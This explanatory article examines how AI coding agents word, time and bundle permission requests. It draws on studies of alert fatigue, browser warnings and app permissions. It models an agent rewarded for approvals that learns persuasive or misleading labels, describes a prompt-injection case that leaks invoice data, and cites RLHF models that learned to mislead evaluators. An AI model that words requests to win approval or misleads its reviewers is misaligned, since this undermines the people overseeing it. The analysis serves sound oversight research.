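# How AI Agents Ask for Permission: The Wording, Timing and Bundling of Requests

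## What a permission request is and how the way of asking can change the answer

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or clicking in a browser. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so most agents pause at certain points and send a permission request, a message that asks a person to allow or refuse an action. The agent waits until the person answers. If the person allows the action, the agent has a grant, and the grant's scope is which actions it covers and for how long. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found such requests in 15 of them.

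A person who approves an agent's request may have understood the action and wanted it, or may have glanced at a short label and pressed Enter. The agent proceeds the same way either way, so the approval is only as reliable as the judgement behind it. That judgement depends partly on the person and partly on how the request describes the action, when it arrives and how much it covers.

### One coding task, from instruction to commit

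Suppose a developer tells Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug that logs users out too early and then commit the fix, or record it in the project's history. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The agent begins by searching the code and reading files, which requires no approval. It then asks permission before changing a file, again before running the project's tests, and again before committing the fix.

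Anthropic publishes a picture of the request for the test step. The request is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) and shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The person can choose from four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the person; and no.

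The plain yes covers one run. The "don't ask again" answer saves a standing rule that approves a whole class of later actions in advance. In an ordinary git project, the rule applies to every future session in that project. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers `npm test` with whatever the agent adds after it. Because `npm test` runs whichever script is set in the project's settings, the developer is also allowing future versions of that script. For file edits, the broader yes lasts only until the session ends.

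When a developer adds a comment to a yes, the software runs the action before passing the comment to the model, so someone who types "yes, but only the login tests" has allowed the full test run. If the developer adds a comment to a no, the agent continues, with the comment as the reason for the refusal. In the main conversation, a no without a comment stops the agent's turn.

The model, the software around it and the company that ships them all shape what the developer sees. The model picks the command and may write the explanation for it. OpenAI's instructions to its coding agent, Codex, have told the model to give a written justification when it wants to run a command outside its usual limits. The software checks the command against the rules and displays the request. Anthropic says that this software, not the model, enforces the rules, so telling the model "never push code" affects what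 it attempts but doesn't block any command.

The company sets the defaults, which can matter more than any wording. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an Auto preset that lets Codex read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking. Codex needs approval to access the network or edit files elsewhere. The preset also write-protects the folder where git keeps the project's history, so in the example above the commit would probably be the first step to produce a request. For the same bug fix, one developer answers at least three requests and a Codex user perhaps one, because the two companies set different defaults.

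### Framing, timing and batching

Framing is how a request describes an action: what it mentions, omits, stresses or recommends. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. If the request mentioned the raw rows, most people would refuse it, even though the action would be the same.

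Timing is when a request arrives, both in the task and in the person's own work. If an agent asks to replace a login library before writing any code, the person can refuse with almost no work lost. If it asks after an hour of edits that depend on the new library, refusing means discarding that work. The person may also be in a meeting by then.

Batching means covering several actions with one decision. OpenAI's *Rules*, a guide to the standing rules in Codex, gives an extreme example, `git add . && rm -rf /`, which prepares files for a commit and then deletes everything on the disk. Approving the line approves both actions. Codex splits simple chains like this before checking them against the rules, so a standing rule that allows `git add` does not also allow the deletion. It checks a script as one piece if the script uses variables, wildcards or redirection.

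Any of these can influence an answer without anyone having planned it, but sometimes the influence is a designer's choice. For example, someone at Anthropic put the offer to switch to auto mode inside a request about running tests. Such choices can also protect the user. Claude Code leaves out the "don't ask again" answer when the prompt cannot show everything that answer would allow.

Sometimes a request biases the answer by accident. Coding agents show commands because they run commands, but the person needs to know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses.

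A third possibility is that the agent has learned which requests succeed. If training rewards finished tasks, and a refusal leaves the task unfinished, training strengthens whatever wording, timing and bundling tended to come before approval. The agent doesn't need any notion of persuasion for this to happen, but it does need some control over the request, which current products give it. Codex, for example, may draft a standing rule and ask the user to accept it, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully. This suggests that an agent could learn to influence the user's answer, but it isn't evidence that any agent has.

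A misleading request looks the same whether it came from a design decision, an accident or a habit the model learned, but the fix differs. A company can reverse a design decision, and it can correct an accident once somebody notices. A learned habit may return in different words after the fix, because the reward that produced it is still there. A more direct remedy is to show only what the software itself has recorded, instead of a description written by the model.

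### Measuring a reviewer

Hossain and colleagues use two rates to measure whether a way of asking leads to worse answers. The unsafe approval rate is the share of requests that should be refused but are approved, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of requests that should be approved and are approved. They report both because an interface can lower unsafe approvals by making people reject everything.

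The overall share of approvals, which is the number companies can most easily collect, is a poor substitute. Take 1,000 requests of which 10 are harmful, and compare four reviewers:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved (of 10) | Legitimate requests approved (of 990) | All approvals | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 990 | 99% | 0% | 100% |
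| Refuses 10 requests at random | 9.9 on average | 980.1 on average | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Approves everything | 10 | 990 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses all harmful requests and 99 legitimate ones | 0 | 891 | 89.1% | 0% | 90% |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same overall approval rate. That rate is *hU* + (1 − *h*)*L*, where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *U* is the approval rate for harmful requests and *L* is the approval rate for legitimate ones. If *h* is 1%, raising *U* from 0 to 100% raises the overall rate by only one percentage point. A high approval rate therefore does not prove that a reviewer is careful or careless. This is also true of the 93% approval rate for Claude Code permission prompts that *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites.

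Proportions like those in the example occur in practice. In a snapshot of its internal use of Codex, OpenAI counted 10,000 actions, of which 720 fell outside the agent's limits and would have interrupted a user. An automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, approved 713 of them and denied 7, or about 1%. Because these are the reviewer's own decisions, calculating an unsafe approval rate would also require an independent judgement of which requests should have been denied.

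### Why people approve harmful requests

When a reviewer approves a harmful request that contained enough information to recognise the harm, there are at least three possible explanations. The first is habituation, which means that the person responds less to a prompt they have seen many times. The second is tiredness or workload, where there are more requests than the person has attention for, even if each one looks new. The third is rarity, because almost every request is fine and people search less well for things they hardly ever find.

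Salerno and colleagues found signs of habituation and overload in 18 interviews and a survey of people who work in software. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely, which sounds like habituation. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests, which suggests overload. These are self-reports, and people are probably less careful than they say.

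The explanations call for different remedies. A prompt that changes its appearance might counter habituation but would not help someone with two hundred prompts to answer. Rest or fewer requests should help with tiredness. Neither remedy would obviously help with rarity, which could affect an alert person in the first half hour of using an unfamiliar tool.

The evidence on rarity comes from visual search. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for a tool among other objects in displays that imitated x-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that a long run of correct "nothing here" answers teaches people to give up the search sooner. Approving a request is the equivalent of answering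 "nothing here" for someone reviewing an agent.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reproduced the effect and then greatly reduced it. Observers missed 10% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when one in fifty did. A second group, who could press a key to reverse the answer they had just given, missed 4%, 10% and 10% respectively. Many of the misses were apparently slips in which people saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. If people make the same slips when answering permission requests, an agent that acts immediately after a yes gives them no chance to correct the mistake, and a few seconds in which to cancel would restore that chance. But slips cannot be the whole explanation, because in later experiments with realistic x-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people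 could correct their answers.

The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Other differences between the clinic and the laboratory may also have affected the results, though Evans and colleagues argue that motivation, if anything, should have been higher in the clinic.

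People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent's harmful permission requests come in many kinds, each rarer than harmful requests overall. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and offers as one possible reason that the task was fairly easy. An obviously destructive command may be similarly easy to spot, but the auditor's `report.csv` is not.

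Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failures, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display the person had not yet looked at. In their own experiments, people got better at detecting real targets when the researchers planted extra displays with known targets and told them afterwards what was there. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. A company could plant test requests among an agent's genuine ones, but a reviewer trained on deletion commands would probably get little better at noticing a leak of invoices.

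Comparing permission requests to suitcases is an analogy. A tool in an x-ray image is visible, whereas the harm in a request may lie in something the request leaves out. Still, the analogy is a reason to read approval experiments carefully. Hossain and colleagues gave each reviewer six harmful requests and six benign ones, which was sensible because making harmful requests rare would have required thousands of trials per person. But if people miss harmful requests more often when they are rare, as they do with items in luggage, the same reviewers would approve a larger share of the harmful requests if only one request in a hundred were harmful.

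## Hospital alerts, browser warnings and app permissions

Doctors, web users and phone owners were answering prompts long before AI agents began sending them, and researchers have recorded hundreds of millions of their answers. These prompts differ in who writes them and what the writer gains from a yes, which affects how far the results apply to agents.

### Alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert, for example that the drug interacts with one the patient already takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Doctors usually override these alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction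 Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) counted 7,098 drug-interaction alerts at one hospital, and doctors overrode 92% of them.

These rates have the same weakness as the overall approval rate for agents, because many overrides are correct. The doctor may already know about the interaction and plan to monitor it. Van der Sijs described alert fatigue as what happens when alerts take so much time and mental energy that clinicians override relevant ones along with irrelevant ones. An override rate of 92% could result from alert fatigue or from a system whose alerts are unhelpful 92% of the time.

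Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the possible causes. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts. In a year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and accepted about a fifth of them, and received about 1,000 drug alerts and accepted almost none.

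Ancker and colleagues tested overload and habituation as explanations for why clinicians override alerts. If overload is a cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer of them. If habituation is a cause, clinicians should accept a new alert often at first and less often as the months pass.

Workload made no difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. Those with more patients than the median accepted 20.7%, and those with fewer accepted 21.7%. But clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Those above the median number per visit accepted 15.8%, against 26.7% for those below it, and in the statistical model each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower acceptance rate. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient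 that year, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats went with a 10% lower acceptance rate. Once clinicians had overridden a reminder, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time.

The study found little evidence of habituation. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccines, had an early peak followed by a decline, and the decline was probably due to patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already dismissing thousands of similar boxes a year in the same software, so they may have stopped paying attention to them long before the new reminders appeared. An earlier trial by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, found that clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

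Because the New York study compares clinicians with one another, some other difference between them could explain the results. It also doesn't measure which overrides were mistakes. A small chart review that Ancker and colleagues cite is more relevant to agents because expert reviewers identified the inappropriate overrides. The only factor they found associated with these was the number of noncritical alerts that had arrived at the same time. If agents' requests work the same way, a harmless request makes a mistake on the next one more likely.

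Removing useless alerts should therefore help, and it did help a little at one children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were retired. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, lists other proposals: ranking alerts by severity, making clinicians justify overriding the severe ones, or using machine learning to hold back alerts that a particular doctor tends to dismiss. So far, each has been shown only to be feasible at single sites. The last would be risky for agents, because an agent that stopped asking about requests a person usually approves would also stop asking about the rare harmful request of the same kind.

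Timing may also explain some of the overrides in the New York study. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders in the New York study appeared at that moment.

### Consent dialogs

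People can also respond out of habit to a prompt they have never seen before if it looks enough like others they know. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The versions differed in wording, button labels and how closely they resembled the licence agreements people click through when they install software.

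The more the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Polite wording and button labels that presented the choice as voluntary both lowered consent. Experiments in social psychology had found, by contrast, that politeness makes people more willing to agree. Böhme and Köpsell think politeness slightly increases willingness among people who consider the request, but also makes the dialog look less like the coercive screens that people accept automatically, and that this second effect is larger. To separate considered answers from automatic ones, they used the time people took and whether they opened the online help. Those are indirect signs, since a person can also answer quickly because the question is easy.

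This might explain why responses to the new hospital reminders didn't start high and then fall with habituation. It also suggests that people could approve an agent's request automatically the first time they see it, because a box with a command and a highlighted "Yes" looks like many other boxes.

Cookie notices, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, provide some evidence on batching. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site over four months. More visitors accepted tracking when the notice offered a single yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, ran a smaller experiment with 150 university students, some of whom saw a highlighted "select all" button. Those students agreed to more uses of their data than the control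 group, remembered their choices less accurately and regretted them more often. Most studies of prompts record only what people clicked, but the regret reported here is some evidence that people did not want to give the extra consent.

### Browser warnings

Browser security warnings are the best evidence that people pay attention to some prompts, although hospital alerts and consent dialogs might suggest that they ignore nearly all of them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used automatic reports from Firefox and Chrome to record how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings concern fake sites that trick visitors, typically into giving up a password. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity. The table shows how often people clicked through to the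 site anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing figures are close to unsafe approval rates, because the list of dangerous sites that triggers these warnings includes very few safe ones. Most people who saw a warning were right to stop, and did. SSL warnings are harder to interpret because many come from harmless sites that are set up incorrectly, and the browser usually cannot distinguish these from an attack. Some of the people who clicked through therefore had good reason to.

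Firefox's SSL warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Akhawe and Felt believe that this contributed to the 37-point gap between the two SSL warnings but doubt that it was the main cause, because the malware and phishing pages also looked different in the two browsers and the gaps there were much smaller.

They also doubt that the number of clicks explains why people clicked through more warnings in Chrome than in Firefox. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning and Chrome required one. But for malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, and people still clicked through more often in Chrome. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on an SSL warning, 84% also made the third. People seem to decide once and then click as many times as they have to. If so, adding "Are you sure?" to an agent's request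 would stop very few of them.

Some of the gap arises because the study counts only warnings that people could bypass. On certain important sites, including PayPal, Chrome did not let people past an SSL warning at all. If Chrome's users would have heeded all of those warnings anyway, leaving them out accounts for up to 15 of the 37 points.

Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions, whereas Chrome showed the warning every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who meets errors on two sites, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. For the same behaviour, Firefox would record one click-through from two warnings (50%) and Chrome would record nine from ten (90%). The "don't ask again" answer in coding agents lowers approval rates in the same way, because it creates a standing rule that removes requests the person was going to approve. The approval rates of two agents with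 different rules therefore can't be compared directly.

People responded to the content of a warning when it was in plain view. Chrome showed the specific problem in the main text, and people clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. Firefox put the problem in a second dialog, where the share of people who confirmed hardly varied by type of error. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" for more detail on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". If an agent puts the most important fact about a command in a collapsed panel, nearly everyone will probably miss it.

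People also showed signs of habituation, clicking through the most common SSL error faster and more often than other SSL errors. Among those who clicked through any SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. However, people may click through a common error quickly because they have correctly learned that it is usually harmless.

The study covers only people who shared usage data, and its Firefox SSL figure rests on 10,976 warnings, all from pre-release versions. But it is still more realistic than the laboratory studies before it, two of which found that 55% to 80% of people clicked through a similar Firefox SSL warning, against 33% in the field. In one of those two, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Experiments on agents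 could overstate unsafe approvals for the same reason. They could also understate them because of the effect of rarity, and the two errors may not cancel out.

### App permissions on phones

Browser warnings are meant to discourage people from continuing, but a phone app's developer wants the user to grant the permission, and decides when to ask and whether to give a reason. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) collected 2,569 permission requests from popular Android apps. Of these, 70% appeared as soon as the app opened, and 16% came with a reason. About half of the reasons gave no information except that the app needed the permission.

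They then asked 473 people to try mock-up apps. Each person used four of them, with a goal for each, such as joining a conference call, and each app asked for a permission along the way. Two of the apps asked at launch and two asked when they needed the permission, and one app in each pair gave a reason. After each app, participants said whether they would grant the permission. They said yes to 74% of requests made at launch without a reason, and to 92% of those made with a reason when the app needed the permission.

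Elbitar and colleagues write that giving a reason made people 173% more likely to grant a permission. This figure refers to the odds, the ratio of yeses to noes, because a starting probability of 74% can't nearly triple. A probability of 74% corresponds to odds of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. Giving a reason multiplies those odds by 2.73, to about 7.8, which raises the probability to about 89%. Asking in context as well multiplies the odds by another 1.48, to 11.5, which raises the probability by only about three more points, to 92%.

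It is less clear whether these were better decisions. Participants who saw a reason felt better informed, but when asked what the reason had been, they recalled at least part of it in only 49% of cases and gave an unrelated answer in 45%. And 37% thought the phone's operating system had written the reason, when it came from the app's developer. The experiment also had no deceptive apps, so it cannot show whether a reason helps people refuse a request they should refuse. Participants were also deciding about an imaginary app, with none of their own data at stake.

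In a later experiment, *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) tested the wording of the reasons apps give for their requests. They split the reasons in real Android apps into parts and recombined these into 320 versions, and 960 people each judged four of them. The most effective addition was the promise "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone." It raised the odds of a grant by 43%, which would take the probability for the plainest request in the experiment from about 64% to about 72%. Participants had no evidence that the promise was true. A reminder that they could later change their minds raised the odds by 28%.

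Naming the function that needed the permission made participants feel better informed but had no detectable effect on their answers. "We would like access" lowered the odds of participants granting the permission by 29% compared with an impersonal "permission is needed", perhaps because it made the permission sound optional. That agrees with what Böhme and Köpsell found in a very different setting, though "Please allow access" had no clear effect. Participants also felt better informed after reading that a privacy policy was available on the app's website, which gave them no information about the permission. Feeling informed therefore seems to be weak evidence that a person has made an informed choice.

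### How Chrome quietens requests that people usually refuse

A phone app that asks at a bad moment is granted permission less often but faces no other penalty. Google's Chrome browser can impose further penalties on websites that ask to send notifications. In March 2020, these requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. In *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) examined more than 800 million notification requests over ten days. People granted 10% on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones.

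On a desktop, people can keep browsing while a notification prompt is open, and the average user ignored 36% of prompts and closed another 37% without choosing. On Android, the prompt stayed in the way until the user dealt with it, and the average user denied 54%. People therefore usually don't grant notification requests, whereas users reportedly approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. One plausible explanation is that people choose whatever gets them back to what they were doing. A reader loses nothing by refusing notifications, but refusing a command may stop the agent in the middle of a job the user wants done.

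Google responded with a quieter prompt, which blocks the request by default and shows a small crossed-out bell that the user can click to allow notifications. In tests on random samples of Chrome users, the versions Google eventually chose reduced grants by 79% on desktop and 89% on Android. Using the quiet prompt everywhere would have silenced many sites whose notifications people wanted, so Chrome uses it selectively. According to *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024), the original design shows it to users who have denied three prompts in a row within 28 days. Users can also turn it on in the settings. The remaining trigger depends on the site.

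To list the sites that should get the quiet notification prompt, Google computes each site's explicit deny rate, which is denials divided by denials plus grants. Prompts that people ignored or closed don't count. A site goes on the list if it has shown at least 1,000 prompts in the past 28 days, if its deny rate is above 49% and among the highest 5% of sites, and if this stays true over repeated counts. On a listed site, 70% of the visitors who would see a prompt get the quiet one, with a message that most people block notifications from the site. The other 30% still get the ordinary prompt, because Google needs their answers to find out whether the site has improved. Once their deny rate has stayed low enough for a set period, such as 28 days, the site comes off the list. The first lists contained around 500 sites for desktop and 2,000 for Android.

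Bilogrevic and colleagues tested the selective version on more than 40 million users. It cut unnecessary actions on prompts by up to 30% and reduced grants by less than 5%. Little changes for the average site, but a site on the list will probably lose most of its new subscribers among the visitors who see the quiet prompt. Its operators can get it off the list by showing the prompt at a better moment or making clear what the site will send.

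This design penalises sites for refusals, so a site can avoid the penalty by deceiving people. If a site tells visitors to click "Allow" to watch a video, many will click it, and the deny rate stays low. Google added a separate rule for such cases. Android Police's *Chrome is cracking down on websites that trick people into enabling notifications* (2020) reported that Chrome 84 would show the quiet prompt on all sites with "abusive permission requests", including requests designed to mislead. Harbach and colleagues later added an on-device machine-learning model to determine when to use the quiet prompt. Harbach (2024) describes a simpler timing rule in Firefox, which lets a site ask to send notifications only if the user has interacted with the page in the last five seconds.

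### From apps to agents

A company that makes an agent could copy much of Chrome's scheme. It could count refusals for each kind of request across all its users and stop the agent from interrupting people with the kinds they usually refuse. But people refuse agents so rarely that most kinds of request would have few refusals to count. A more serious problem is that an agent can reduce refusals by asking more persuasively as well as by asking for less. Google can look for websites that mislead people because a site's request tends to stay the same from one visitor to the next, whereas an agent may describe the same command differently each time.

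The results from hospitals and browsers should also be applied to agents with care, because the prompts differ. A hospital alert warns against something the doctor has already chosen to do, and the software gains nothing either way. A browser warning is similar. When an agent asks permission, it has proposed the action and often written the description, and the user mostly wants the task finished, so the screen may show no reason to refuse. The 7.2% click-through rate on Firefox's malware warning is therefore a poor guide to how often people would approve a harmful request from an agent. It is more relevant to what might happen if a separate program, with no stake in the task, put a warning next to the request.

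The findings about attention probably carry over better, because they depend less on who wrote the prompt. Agents also send many similar requests in a row, often in the same box, to users who would rather be doing something else. If the New York results apply, a company would help users more by removing repeated requests than by reducing their overall work. An agent that words each request afresh might hold people's attention longer than a fixed text. But people accepted unfamiliar consent dialogs because of how they looked, so new wording in the same box may not be enough.

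Phone permissions are the closest comparison because an app, like an agent, asks for something it needs. But an app's developer controls less of the request than an agent might. The operating system supplies the dialog and a short, fixed list of permissions, so "camera" means the same thing in every app. The developer writes only the reason, yet more than a third of participants mistook it for the system's own words. Elbitar and colleagues suggest putting the app's name before the reason. Makers of agents could do the same with any description the model wrote, particularly when it appears in the same box as the command.

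It would be harder to check whether an agent's reasons are true than an app's. A developer writes an app's reason once, and Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel propose that app stores compare it with what the app does before approving the app. An agent writes its reason when it asks, so no one can review it beforehand. It can mention a deadline the user brought up an hour ago, or repeat a phrase that worked last time. One experiment used 960 people to measure the effect of a single reassuring sentence. A company that trains an agent on its users' approvals could collect far more answers than that, even if no one set out to study persuasion.

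## A worked model: an agent rewarded for finishing tasks chooses how to ask

Suppose an agent needs permission to take an action. It chooses a message, and the user reads it and allows or refuses the action. If the user allows it, the agent finishes the task and receives a reward of 1; otherwise the reward is 0. The reward does not depend on whether the user actually wants the action.

In this model, the agent's message affects the user's answer, the answer determines whether the agent finishes the task, and finishing produces the reward. The message affects the reward in no other way, so rewording a request can raise the reward only by making the user more likely to say yes.

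### The incentive to influence the answer

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general definition that covers this case. They draw a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, starting with the agent's decision and ending with its utility, which here is the reward. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on something in between, such as the user's answer, if influencing it is a way of gaining utility. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

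*E*[*U*(*X_d*)] ≠ *E*[*U*]

A policy is a rule for choosing messages, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected reward. *U* is the reward, *X* is the user's answer, and *d* is a message the agent could send. *U*(*X_d*) is the reward if the user's answer were the one *d* would have produced and everything else stayed the same. The expected values of *U* and *U*(*X_d*) both depend on what the agent knows when it chooses a message.

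Suppose the agent's best message gets a yes 90% of the time and a blunter one gets a yes 60% of the time. Replacing the answer to the best message with the answer to the blunter one lowers the expected reward from 0.9 to 0.6, so the incentive exists. If the user approves everything whatever the message, the replacement doesn't change the expected reward, and there is no incentive.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, the system could therefore get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

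A trained model may not have learned to act on an incentive in the diagram, because the definition concerns optimal policies and training may never find one. The definition also doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such an incentive from intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy. The definition covers honest as well as dishonest influence, since an agent that clearly explains a useful command also gets approval by influencing the user's answer. To show when misleading the user yields more reward than informing them, the worked model needs to include what the user believes.

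### How labels can win approval from a user who understands them

The method for this comes from an economics paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), which describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if a defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The judge knows 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses to use and must report the results honestly. His best investigation implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants it implicates are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it implicates. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

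A permission request can work in the same way. Suppose an agent proposes 90 actions, of which 72 are wanted and 18 (20%) are unwanted. The user approves an action when the chance that it is unwanted is at most 10%, which would suit someone for whom one unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good. The agent knows which actions are unwanted and labels every action "routine" or "needs care".

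Without labels, every action has a 20% chance of being unwanted, so the user refuses all 90. If the agent labels the 18 unwanted actions "needs care" and the other 72 "routine", the user approves the 72, or 80% of the total. The agent can get more approved by labelling eight of the unwanted actions "routine" as well. Exactly 10% of the 80 "routine" actions are then unwanted, and the user approves them all, which is 88.9% of the total and includes 44% of the unwanted actions. If the agent labelled a ninth unwanted action "routine", the unwanted share would rise to 11% and the user would refuse everything.

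The last column of the table counts 1 for each wanted action the user approves and −9 for each unwanted one.

| How the agent labels actions | Approved (of 90) | Unwanted actions approved (of 18) | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate labels | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| The agent's best labels, and the user knows how it assigns them | 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Everything "routine", and the user believes the labels are accurate | 90 | 18 | −90 |

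The agent's best labels work because a user who knows the labelling rule knows that one "routine" action in ten is unwanted, but not which one. Refusing all 80 would avoid eight unwanted actions but lose 72 wanted ones, and for this user the gain and the loss are equal. The user therefore ends up no better off than if they had refused everything. Their beliefs are also correct on average, as Bayes' rule requires, because 80 actions with a 10% chance of being unwanted and ten that are certainly unwanted make 18 unwanted actions in 90. The agent has concentrated as much of the doubt as it can in those ten requests, which the user would have refused anyway.

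Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender chooses the rule in advance and cannot distort the result afterwards. They show that no other way of communicating would get the sender a better result, so 80 approvals is the most the agent can get from a user who interprets its messages correctly. A trained model partly fits the assumption, because its habits stay the same until the company updates it. But users can't inspect those habits and have to infer them from experience.

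If the user believes the labels are accurate, the agent can label everything "routine" and get all 90 approvals. Once the user realises that the agent would call anything "routine", they learn nothing from the label and go back to refusing everything, so the agent gets no reward. How soon the user realises this depends on how visible unwanted actions are afterwards. For example, people notice deleted files sooner than they notice a copy of their invoices on someone else's server.

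A 20% share of unwanted actions is also probably much higher than most users face. If only 1% of actions were unwanted, this user would approve everything by default, and the agent would do best to reveal nothing. So the model predicts vague requests rather than carefully sorted ones when unwanted actions are rare.

A user can protect themselves by refusing some requests that look worth approving. If the user refused every action with more than a 1% chance of being unwanted, the agent could get only 4% of the unwanted actions approved, even with its best labels, and the user would keep about 65 of a possible 72 points of benefit. But the agent would first have to learn that vaguer labels no longer work, and until it did, the user would refuse nearly everything.

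### What trained models have learned

The best-known evidence that training on human approval can teach models to mislead comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

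Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterward, although its programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the students thought of. For the stories, the share of wrong answers that 35 evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after training with one reward, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

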